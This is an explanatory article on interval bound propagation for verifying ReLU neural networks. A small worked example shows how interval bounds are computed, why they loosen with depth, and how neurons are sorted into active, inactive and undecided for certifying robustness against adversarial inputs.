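# Interval bound propagation through ReLU networks: active, inactive and undecided neurons, and the linear bounds for undecided ones

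## The question a certified bound answers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving statements about a neural network's output for every input in a region. It belongs to the field of neural network verification, which seeks mathematical proofs about trained networks where ordinary practice relies on tests. Much of the demand for such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network's answer changes. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) shows a photograph of a giant panda that an image classifier labels as a goldfish after such an alteration. Ruling this out for a given photograph requires a proof that no permitted alteration changes the label.

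IBP starts with lower and upper bounds on the inputs and computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. These bounds show that some neurons are on for every input in the region and that others are off for every input in it. The rest are undecided, meaning they may be either. Linear relaxation with back-substitution can start from these bounds. It encloses each undecided neuron's output between two straight lines and substitutes the lines back through the network to the input, where simple arithmetic gives a bound on the network's output. Adjusting the lines, splitting the problem into cases or training the network differently can tighten that bound.

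Ramon Moore gave interval arithmetic its modern form in his book *Interval Analysis* (1966). It replaces each number in a calculation with a pair of bounds, so that the final pair encloses the true result despite rounding and measurement errors. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used it to obtain basic bounds on every neuron before a more computationally demanding search, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives the same calculation as one way to get such bounds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) dates the first use in verification to 2018, but these two papers from 2017 contradict that. The new development in 2018 was training networks with the bounds as part of the objective, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) did in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation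 for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, and Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) did in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The second paper relied on plain intervals.

### Network, region and margin

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns it into the neuron's output h = max(0, z), so positive numbers pass unchanged and negative numbers become zero. With h⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input, layer k computes

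z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, then h⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾),

where W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights, b⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the biases, and the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. The last layer has no ReLU. Its pre-activations are the scores, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, define a ReLU network in the same way up to a change of letters. Apart from the maximum, every operation here is linear up to a constant. If one knew for each neuron which side of zero its pre-activation fell on, the whole network would collapse into a single linear formula, and bounding it over a box would be easy.

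The input region is the set of inputs for which the claim must hold. For images, it is usually all points within a distance ε of a given input x₀ in every coordinate, which form a box centred on x₀. Ehlers instead starts from safety cases, in which an engineer describes a set of conditions and the output the network should give under them. One of his two case studies concerns collision avoidance. He also concedes that nobody has a complete formal description of what separates a handwritten 2 from a 7, so nobody can verify that a digit classifier is right in all cases. Any proof covers only the specified region, so its practical value depends on how well that region was chosen.

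The margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. The claim to prove is

m(x) > 0 for every x in the input region.

With K classes there are K − 1 rivals, and the network's answer is safe over the region only if all K − 1 margins stay positive. Li and colleagues state this as a minimisation problem, in which one finds the smallest margin over the region and checks that it exceeds zero. Finding that minimum exactly takes a lot of computation for large networks, but a positive certified lower bound on the margin is enough. The bound provably lies at or below the minimum, so if it is positive, the minimum is too.

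### The worked network

One small network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], so the region is the box with ε = 1 around the origin. Its four hidden neurons have the pre-activations

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- z3 = x1 + 2
- z4 = x2 − 2

and each outputs h = max(0, z). There are two classes, with scores

- A = h1 + h2 + h3 + 2.5
- B = 2·h3 + h4

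The claim is that class A wins on the whole square. Four inputs, worked through by hand, give this:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | A | B | m = A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0.2, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

This network is small enough for an exact answer. Subtracting the scores gives m = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 + 2.5. Since x1 is at least −1, z3 is at least 1, so its ReLU changes nothing and h3 = x1 + 2. Since x2 is at most 1, z4 is at most −1, so h4 = 0. What remains is

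m = h1 + h2 − x1 + 0.5.

For the other two neurons, use the identity max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2. The pre-activations z1 and z2 add up to 2·x1, so

h1 + h2 = x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2.

Of the two absolute values on the right, one equals |x1| + |x2| and the other equals the difference between |x1| and |x2|. (Which is which depends on whether x1 and x2 have the same sign.) Their sum is therefore twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, and half of it is max(|x1|, |x2|). The x1 in front cancels against the −x1 contributed by h3, which leaves

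m = max(|x1|, |x2|) + 0.5.

On the square, the maximum ranges from 0 at the centre to 1 along the whole edge. The true range of the margin is therefore [0.5, 1.5], so class A always wins by at least 0.5. The proof relies on the two copies of x1 cancelling across different neurons. A method that bounds each neuron separately cannot use that cancellation, and this causes much of the precision loss on this example.

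### Why tests and attacks cannot settle the claim

Running the network on one input gives the margin only at that input. A zero or negative margin disproves the claim, but a positive one leaves it open because the region contains infinitely many other inputs. In the worked network, the margin is 1.5 at the four corners of the square and at the midpoints of its four edges, so someone who tested only those eight points could easily take it for a constant. Its lowest value is 0.5, in the middle of the square.

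If the constant in score A were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the margin would be max(|x1|, |x2|) − 0.1, which is negative on a square around the origin that fills 1% of the region. A hundred random inputs would miss that square about 37% of the time. More samples solve the problem when there are two inputs, but with d inputs, a cube one tenth as wide as the region in every direction fills only 10⁻ᵈ of it, and even small images have hundreds of inputs. There are still too many images to test if we count only those that a file can store. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may move up or down by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are up to 5³⁰⁷² versions of the image, a number with more than two thousand digits.

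An attack is a more directed search than random sampling. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point of the region, repeatedly steps in a direction that lowers the margin, and moves back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the region. It would find the pocket in the altered worked network at once, since the margin there slopes down towards the centre from every side. Larger networks have many separate dips, and a descent can end in the wrong one. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small convolutional network and a handwritten eight. With 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the worst alteration of size 0.1 that PGD found still left the image classified as "eight". An exhaustive search found another alteration of the same permitted size that changed the classification to "two".

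Even much longer attacks can miss counterexamples. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks and planted ten counterexamples in each, which are points inside the permitted regions where the network gives a wrong answer. They also trained the networks to answer correctly wherever an attack was likely to look. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, along with AutoAttack, which combines several attack strategies. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived these attacks and went into the benchmark. In two networks, the team measured the distance from the planted counterexamples to inputs that the network classified correctly. It averaged less than 0.001, while the regions had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

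Zhou and colleagues built these networks to conceal their errors, so the count does not measure how often ordinary networks conceal theirs. It does show that a very thorough attack can fail to refute a false claim, even with as few as ten inputs. Li and colleagues also note that researchers have repeatedly adapted attacks to break defences that rested on resistance to known attacks. The margin at any tested input is at or above the minimum margin, and a better attack finds an input with a lower margin. A certificate needs a number at or below the minimum, which testing cannot supply, however many inputs are tested, without a further argument about the points in between.

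### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input region and a claim, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it returns "holds" only when the region contains no counterexample to the claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim as "holds" or "violated". The two properties are independent. For example, a program that always returns "unknown" is sound but settles no claims.

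Bound propagation is sound because, at each step, it replaces the set of values a layer can produce with a larger set that contains it and is simpler to describe, such as a box. If the margin is positive everywhere on the larger set, it is also positive on the real one, and the claim is proved. A negative lower bound does not disprove the claim, because the negative values may come from combinations of neuron outputs that no input in the region produces. Bound propagation alone is therefore incomplete, though a verifier can make it complete by dividing the problem into cases.

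A failed certificate therefore does not show that the claim is false. According to Li and colleagues, either the network errs somewhere in the region or the method was too loose to prove that it does not. Only a counterexample shows that the network errs. A complete verifier removes this ambiguity, because if it finishes without a proof, a counterexample must exist.

The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, scores these outcomes. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a correct answer scores 10 points, "unknown" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one false certificate cancels fifteen correct results. SuperSimple, one of the simpler entrants, first runs a PGD attack, then computes bounds, and returns "unknown" if the bounds do not suffice. SobolBox, another simple entrant, samples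 the region, refines the most extreme samples by optimisation, and reports that the property holds if the resulting range of outputs excludes a violation. That range can only be too small, so these verdicts are test results rather than proofs, though they may well be right most of the time. SobolBox's developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

In the worked network, the true minimum margin is 0.5, so a valid lower bound L can be at most 0.5. A method that returns L = 0.3 has certified class A. If it returns L = −0.2, the bound is valid but the verdict is "unknown", even though class A always wins. If it returns L = 0.7, the method is faulty, because the margin at the origin is 0.5. Its conclusion that class A always wins is still true, but the bound doesn't prove it. Similarly, a valid upper bound U must be at least 1.5, the true maximum. The true range has width 1, so any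 extra width in the interval [L, U] is precision the method has lost.

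## Pushing intervals through the layers

IBP starts from the box of permitted inputs and alternates between two rules, one for a layer's weighted sums and one for its ReLUs. Each rule takes a box containing every possible input to that step and returns a box containing every possible output.

### The affine step

A layer's weighted sums and biases, z = Wh + b, form an affine map, which means a linear map plus a constant. Suppose that each output hⱼ of the previous layer lies between two known numbers pⱼ and qⱼ. (For the first layer, h is the input x itself.) Neuron i's pre-activation is a sum of terms Wᵢⱼhⱼ plus a bias. Inside a box every hⱼ can move without regard to the others, so each term can take its own smallest value. That value is Wᵢⱼpⱼ if the weight is positive and Wᵢⱼqⱼ if it is negative. For the largest value, p and q trade places. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with zeros in place of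 its negative entries, and W⁻ the matrix W with zeros in place of its positive entries. Then

l = W⁺p + W⁻q + b,

u = W⁺q + W⁻p + b.

Tsay (2026) writes the rule in this form in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*. For the neuron z2 = x1 − x2 of the worked network, with both inputs in [−1, 1], the rule gives the lower bound l = 1·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −2 and the upper bound u = 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2.

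The step is sound, meaning that lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every h in the box. Each term Wᵢⱼhⱼ is at least Wᵢⱼpⱼ if the weight is positive and at least Wᵢⱼqⱼ if it is negative, and adding these inequalities gives zᵢ ≥ lᵢ. The upper bound follows in the same way. The bounds are also as tight as possible for a single neuron, since some corner of the box gives exactly lᵢ and the opposite corner gives uᵢ.

A box also has a centre μ = (p + q)/2 and a radius r = (q − p)/2, with one entry for each coordinate, and these lead to the same bounds by another route. Every h in the box equals μ + δ for some δ with |δⱼ| ≤ rⱼ, so

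z = Wμ + b + Wδ.

Only the last term varies. Its i-th entry is the sum of the products Wᵢⱼδⱼ, which can never exceed the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ in absolute value. It reaches that limit when each δⱼ is as large as it can be and has the same sign as its weight. The new box therefore has

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The bias moves the box without changing its size.

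Computing l and u directly takes four matrix-vector products: W⁺p, W⁻q, W⁺q and W⁻p. Gowal and colleagues use the centre and radius instead because these take only two, Wμ and |W|r. The two methods give the same bounds because W⁺ + W⁻ = W and W⁺ − W⁻ = |W|. Adding the formulas for l and u and halving the result gives (W⁺ + W⁻)(p + q)/2 + b, which is Wμ + b. Subtracting l from u and halving gives (W⁺ − W⁻)(q − p)/2, which is |W|r.

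### The ReLU step

The function max(0, z) never decreases as z grows. If l ≤ z ≤ u, then

max(0, l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ max(0, u),

so the rule replaces (l, u) with (max(0, l), max(0, u)), and the inequality is itself the proof of soundness. Gowal and colleagues note that the same rule works for any activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid. It needs the two ends of the interval, so a program that uses centres and radii has to convert back before each ReLU. The conversion costs little next to the matrix products.

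Plain IBP treats active, inactive and undecided neurons the same way, by replacing any negative end of the input interval [l, u] with zero. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and the interval stays [l, u]. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive and the interval becomes [0, 0]. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided and the interval becomes [0, u]. In each case, the result is the exact range of the ReLU's output over [l, u].

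The proof for the whole network is by induction over the layers. The input lies in its box by definition. If a layer's outputs lie in their box, then the next layer's pre-activations lie in theirs by the affine rule, and its outputs lie in theirs by the ReLU rule. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) follows this pattern in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It requires a sound rule for each kind of operation in the network, and soundness for the whole network then follows by induction over the operations in the order they are evaluated. The argument given here assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not account for rounding by computers.

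### The worked network

With both inputs in [−1, 1], the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The two rules give the following intervals for the hidden neurons.

| Pre-activation | Centre | Radius | Interval (l, u) | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z2 = x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z3 = x1 + 2 | 2 | 1 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
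| z4 = x2 − 2 | −2 | 1 | [−3, −1] | [0, 0] |

All of these intervals are exact, because each neuron reaches both ends of its interval somewhere on the square. IBP has not yet loosened the bounds on any neuron considered on its own.

Score A = h1 + h2 + h3 + 2.5 lies between 0 + 0 + 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. Score B = 2·h3 + h4 lies between 2 and 6. Subtracting the highest B score from the lowest A score gives a lower bound of 3.5 − 6 = −2.5 on the margin, and subtracting the lowest B score from the highest A score gives an upper bound of 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. The true range is [0.5, 1.5], so A always scores higher than B, but the lower bound of −2.5 is too loose to certify this.

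### Merging the last layer with the margin

Part of that gap is easy to recover. The bound of −2.5 takes h3 = 1 when it computes score A and h3 = 3 when it computes score B, although h3 is one neuron with one value at a time. Since the last layer has no ReLU, one can subtract the scores before bounding them, as in the exact calculation:

m = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 + 2.5.

The output box has centre (1, 1, 2, 0) and radius (1, 1, 1, 0), so the margin has centre 1 + 1 − 2 − 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and radius 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, which gives the interval [−0.5, 5.5]. The lower bound has risen by 2 but is still negative, so the verdict remains "unknown".

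Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer. It never makes the bound worse, because both calculations give the margin the same centre and merging never gives it a larger radius. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the weights of hⱼ in the correct class's score and in the rival's. Bounding the scores separately gives a radius of Σ(|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|)rⱼ, while merging gives Σ|aⱼ − bⱼ|rⱼ. The two are equal unless some neuron with a nonzero radius has weights of the same sign in both scores. In the worked network only h3 does, with weights 1 and 2, and it accounts for the whole difference between the radii of 5 and 3. With K classes, the K − 1 differences replace the K scores as the network's last layer, so merging adds almost no computation. In the training experiments of Gowal and colleagues, merging gave a small but consistent improvement, most noticeable for models of limited capacity.

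IBP does better on smaller regions. If the inputs range over [−ε, ε] instead of [−1, 1], with ε at most 2, then h3 is at most 2 + ε, h4 is still 0, and h1 and h2 can still be 0. The merged lower bound is therefore 0 + 0 − (2 + ε) − 0 + 2.5 = 0.5 − ε. Bounding the scores separately gives (4.5 − ε) − (4 + 2ε) = 0.5 − 3ε.

| Radius ε | Lower bound, separate scores | Lower bound, merged | True minimum |
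|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

IBP certifies class A only for radii below 0.5, or below one sixth without merging. Class A actually wins at every radius below 4.5. The scores first tie at the corner (−4.5, 4.5) of the square of radius 4.5, where both equal 2.5.

### What the box forgets

The merged bound of −0.5 comes from setting h1 = 0, h2 = 0 and h3 = 3. Each of these values occurs somewhere on the square, but they never occur together. If h1 and h2 are both zero, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and adding these gives x1 ≤ 0, but h3 = 3 requires x1 = 1. The upper bound of 5.5 is also unattainable, since h1 = 2 and h2 = 2 both require x1 = 1 while h3 = 1 requires x1 = −1. The box includes these impossible combinations because it holds a separate interval for each neuron and does not record that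 all three depend on x1.

The pair (z1, z2) stays within a diamond that covers half the area of its box. By the identity from the exact calculation, |z1| + |z2| is at most 2 on the square, so the diamond's corners are at the midpoints of the box's edges. The next layer's bounds must also hold for the other half of the box, which the pair never reaches.

Interval arithmetic has two standard names for losses of this kind, and *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) defines both. The dependency problem arises when a variable occurs several times in a formula and the calculation lets each occurrence vary separately. For x between 0 and 1, for example, interval subtraction gives x − x the range [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The wrapping effect is the loss from using a box to enclose a set that is not a box. In a network the two are largely the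 same loss. The formula for the margin contains x1 several times, and the diamond shows those repeated occurrences geometrically. *InTAct* (2025), a method for networks that learn a series of tasks, avoids both losses by bounding the change in one affine layer at a time, where each input appears only once in the formula for each output.

IBP also ignores how an undecided neuron's output depends on its pre-activation. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates, it allows every pair (z, h) in a rectangle. For z1 the rectangle is [−2, 2] by [0, 2], which includes the pair z1 = −2, h1 = 2 that no ReLU can produce. Interval bounds can also be very loose in a network with no undecided neurons.

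### Ten layers without an undecided neuron

Take the first two neurons of the worked network and use them as a layer that repeats. The map

T(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2, x1 − x2)

sends a pair of numbers to its sum and its difference. Applying it twice gives (2·x1, 2·x2), so two layers simply double the input, and ten layers multiply it by 2⁵ = 32. If the input box has radius 1, the true output box has radius 32.

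IBP computes the radius with |T|, whose entries are all 1. Each new radius is the sum of the two old ones, so the radius doubles at every layer and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1024.

| Layers | True radius | Radius from IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 | 32 | 1024 |

Adding biases that lift each interval to zero or above makes this a ReLU network in which every neuron is active. With inputs in [−1, 1], biases of (2, 2) in the first layer and (0, 2ᵏ) in each later layer k raise every lower bound to exactly zero. IBP's box at layer k is then [0, 2ᵏ⁺¹] in both coordinates, so no pre-activation falls below zero and the ReLUs change nothing. At the tenth layer, the true range of both coordinates is [992, 1056], but IBP gives [0, 2048], so it cannot prove the true claim that the first output stays above 900.

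The first layer's bounds in this table are tight because propagating a box through one affine step gives the smallest box around the result. The bounds become loose at the second layer, which adds x1 + x2 to x1 − x2. The x2 terms cancel, but interval propagation treats the sum and the difference as unrelated numbers between −2 and 2, so it allows their total to reach 4.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula for networks without ReLUs. If every input may move by ε, the true radii are the entries of |W⁽ᴸ⁾···W⁽¹⁾|ε, and IBP's are those of |W⁽ᴸ⁾|···|W⁽¹⁾|ε, where ε also denotes the vector with this value in every entry. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel. The paper also shows that, for two such layers, IBP is tight for every input box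 exactly when no input and output are joined by two paths whose products of weights have opposite signs. In the map T applied twice, the two paths from x2 to the first output have the products +1 and −1, so the condition fails.

Networks without negative weights always meet this condition. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) notes that IBP then reduces to evaluating each layer once at the lower bounds and once at the upper bounds. If both neurons in the ten-layer example computed x1 + x2, the true radius would also be 1024, and IBP would be exact. But Mao and colleagues note that banning negative weights significantly reduces a network's expressiveness and performance.

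In wider layers, the boxes' growth depends on the weights, but the same factor appears in two separate analyses. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) study random orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect a set without stretching it (the map T is such a map multiplied by √2). For layers of n neurons, they find that IBP widens the box by about √(2n/π) at every layer, whereas the true box widens by that factor only once, however many layers there are. For n = 500 the factor is about 18, so after ten layers IBP's radius would be around 3·10¹² times the original, while the true radius would still be about 18 times the original. Mao and colleagues consider two layers of random Gaussian weights, a common starting point for training, and find that IBP's box is wider than the true one by practically the same factor. With a ReLU between the two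 layers, the excess is smaller by a factor of about √2 when the layer is wide.

The loss occurs in trained networks as well as in those with random weights. Mao and colleagues measure it by dividing the width of the smallest possible output box by the width of IBP's, so that 1 means no loss. They use regions so small that no neuron is undecided, which leaves dependence between neurons as the only source of loss. For a four-layer network for small colour photographs, trained on the results of PGD attacks, the ratio was about 0.001, so IBP's box was roughly a thousand times as wide as necessary. Training with the interval bounds in the objective can bring the ratio close to 1, though *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that some of the loss remains whatever the weights.

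Putting a box around the final result loses nothing needed to check the claim, since Mao and colleagues show that the claim holds exactly when the smallest box around the margins contains only positive values. The loss comes from the boxes around the intermediate results. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this geometric loss, and distinguish it from functional loss, which comes from the linear bounds a method then places on the ReLUs. The ten-layer example has only geometric loss. Their paper studies input regions defined by a maximum straight-line distance from the original input. Boxes fit these regions especially badly, because the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

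Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, compared plain interval arithmetic with a method that tracks shared inputs by storing each neuron as a linear formula in the inputs, plus a new variable for each undecided neuron. On a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and input intervals of width 0.02, the average output width was 1,088.51 with intervals and 1.20 with formulas. The two methods also treat undecided neurons differently, so tracking shared inputs may not explain the whole gap.

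Loose bounds lead to failed certificates. George and colleagues ran plain IBP on 30 robustness claims about networks that classify handwritten digits, and it certified none of them. Linear bounds in the same system certified 6, and an external program that also adjusts the slopes of those bounds certified 13.

### What IBP costs

An ordinary forward pass multiplies each weight matrix by one vector. IBP multiplies W by the centre and |W| by the radius, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives the figure as four network evaluations, which matches the four products in the version that separates weights by sign. Both versions give the intervals for every hidden neuron and the output in a single sweep. The same paper estimates that methods based on linear bounds need a number of evaluations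 proportional to the number of inputs to obtain all of these intervals.

Running times also depend on the hardware and the implementation. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 2 minutes with a competing method based on a tighter relaxation. Szász and Bánhelyi found a much smaller gap between their formulas and intervals. For the network with 1,024 neurons per layer, their formulas took 0.092 seconds on an ordinary processor, and intervals took 0.058 seconds. On a graphics processor the times were 0.0046 and 0.00089 seconds, so intervals were about five times as fast.

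## Sorting neurons into active, inactive and undecided

The bounds [l, u] on a hidden neuron's pre-activation z determine whether the neuron is active, inactive or undecided. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active, and its output h equals z on the whole region. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive, and h = 0 on the whole region. If l < 0 < u, it is undecided, because the bounds allow z to be positive or negative.

A neuron whose interval has centre c and radius r is undecided exactly when |c| < r. Other names for the three classes are common. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call them stably active, stably inactive and unstable. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, call undecided neurons ambiguous.

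A neuron counts as settled if either bound is exactly zero, because the ReLU changes nothing when l = 0 and always outputs zero when u = 0. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) uses the same boundaries. A program that tests for l > 0 and u < 0 instead is still sound, but it treats some settled neurons as undecided. A neuron with l = u = 0 satisfies both l ≥ 0 and u ≤ 0, and the choice of label doesn't matter because h = 0 either way. Hjort and Rezine's procedure returns "inactive" because it tests u ≤ 0 first. Leaving such a neuron undecided could crash a program, since the usual upper line for undecided neurons has slope u/(u − l), which would be 0/0.

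*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presents an early complete verifier, describes a shortcut for neurons whose lower bound is slightly below zero. The shortcut raises the bound to zero and treats the neuron as active, which removes the inputs with slightly negative z from the search. Any counterexample among the remaining inputs is real, but if there is none, the claim may still fail on the removed inputs.

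### What each verdict permits

A verifier can replace an active neuron's ReLU with the identity and merge its weighted sum into the next layer. It can delete an inactive neuron and its outgoing weights. Both changes leave the network's output unchanged on the input region, though usually not outside it. For an undecided neuron, the verifier has to approximate the ReLU or consider its two cases separately.

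In the worked network, z1 and z2 have the interval [−2, 2] and are undecided. The neuron z3, with [1, 3], is active, and z4, with [−3, −1], is inactive. Replacing h3 by x1 + 2 and h4 by 0, as in the exact calculation, leaves

m = h1 + h2 − x1 + 0.5.

This substitution does not tighten plain interval bounds. With h1 and h2 in [0, 2] and x1 in [−1, 1], the lower bound is still 0 + 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The substitution helps when a method also expresses its bounds on h1 and h2 in terms of x1 and x2, because the copies of x1 can then cancel.

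If no neuron is undecided, the network is a single affine function on the region, and one affine step gives its exact range. In the ten-layer example every neuron is active, so the first output is 32·x1 + 1024, which is at least 992. This proves that the output stays above 900, which could not be proved from IBP's own interval. Intervals far too wide to prove a claim directly can still be good enough to sort the neurons.

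### "Undecided" describes the computed bounds

Because the bounds are valid, a neuron labeled "active" or "inactive" has that status for every input in the region. A neuron is labeled "undecided" when its computed interval crosses zero. Its pre-activation may take both signs on the region, or the neuron may be active for every input, or inactive for every input, with an interval too wide to show it.

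IBP's intervals are exact in the first hidden layer, as Tjeng and colleagues note, so an undecided neuron there is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. Both z1 and z2 in the worked network are examples.

Deeper layers can contain neurons that are undecided only because of loose bounds. Suppose the margin m were the pre-activation of a further hidden neuron instead of the network's output. Its true range is [0.5, 1.5], so the neuron would be active for every input in the square, but IBP's interval is [−0.5, 5.5], which leaves the neuron undecided.

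The discrepancy can grow quickly with depth. At the tenth layer of the ten-layer example, the true radius is 32 and IBP's is 1024. If that layer's biases were changed to centre a neuron's interval at c, IBP would leave the neuron undecided whenever |c| < 1024, although it changes sign only when |c| < 32. Loose bounds also widen the intervals in later layers, because a truly active neuron that IBP leaves undecided passes on an interval that starts at zero instead of at its true minimum.

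A neuron's classification therefore depends on the bounding method as well as on the network and the region. Tjeng and colleagues describe three methods, in order of increasing computation: interval arithmetic, a linear program that approximates the ReLUs, and an exact search for each neuron's range. Exact search would leave a neuron undecided only if it really switches within the region, but it can take exponential time. Their verifier starts with interval arithmetic and uses the linear program only for neurons that are still undecided, because tighter bounds on a neuron already known to be active or inactive would not improve their formulation of the problem. On one network for handwritten digits, computing the bounds this way took 3.44 seconds per image, compared with 7.66 seconds when they used the linear program from the start.

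The size of the region matters too. If the inputs of the worked network range over [−ε, ε], the sorting changes as follows.

| Radius ε | z1 and z2 | z3 | z4 | Undecided neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0], settled | [2, 2], active | [−2, −2], inactive | 0 |
| 1 | [−2, 2], undecided | [1, 3], active | [−3, −1], inactive | 2 |
| 2 | [−4, 4], undecided | [0, 4], active | [−4, 0], inactive | 2 |
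| 3 | [−6, 6], undecided | [−1, 5], undecided | [−5, 1], undecided | 4 |

Enlarging the region never narrows IBP's intervals, so as ε grows, a settled neuron can become undecided but not the reverse. For ε up to 2, the extra neuron with pre-activation m has the lower bound 0.5 − ε, so IBP would classify it as active up to ε = 0.5 and undecided above that.

Shrinking the region does not always settle a neuron. The pre-activations z1 and z2 are zero at the origin and take both signs on every square around it. In an example from Hjort and Rezine, a network computes the larger of two inputs x and y between 0 and 1, using a neuron with pre-activation y − x. After n halvings of the range of x, keeping the upper half each time, y − x can still reach 1/2ⁿ. It can also be negative as long as y can be less than 1, so the neuron stays undecided.

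### Why undecided neurons make exact answers expensive

If we fix each undecided neuron as on or off, the network becomes affine. The conditions z ≥ 0 for neurons that are on and z ≤ 0 for those that are off are then linear in the inputs, so finding the smallest margin for that pattern of states is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The worked network has two undecided neurons and therefore four patterns.

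| z1 | z2 | Part of the square | Margin there | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | x1 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | off | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x2 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | on | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | −x2 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | off | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | −x1 + 0.5 | 0.5 |

The four parts cover the square, which confirms the exact minimum of 0.5.

With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive neurons, though some may be impossible. With two inputs, for example, k neurons in the first layer correspond to k straight lines, which cut the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 pieces. For k = 20, that gives at most 211 patterns instead of about a million. But with k or more inputs, all 2ᵏ patterns can occur, and images have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

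*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains that a general-purpose solver that treats every ReLU as a choice between two cases may have to try all the combinations. Katz and colleagues worked with networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2·10⁹⁰. Their solver, Reluplex, reduces the number of cases by delaying the splits. It searches for a counterexample while letting some ReLU equations be temporarily false, corrects them one by one, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repeated corrections. In their experiments, many ReLUs never needed a split.

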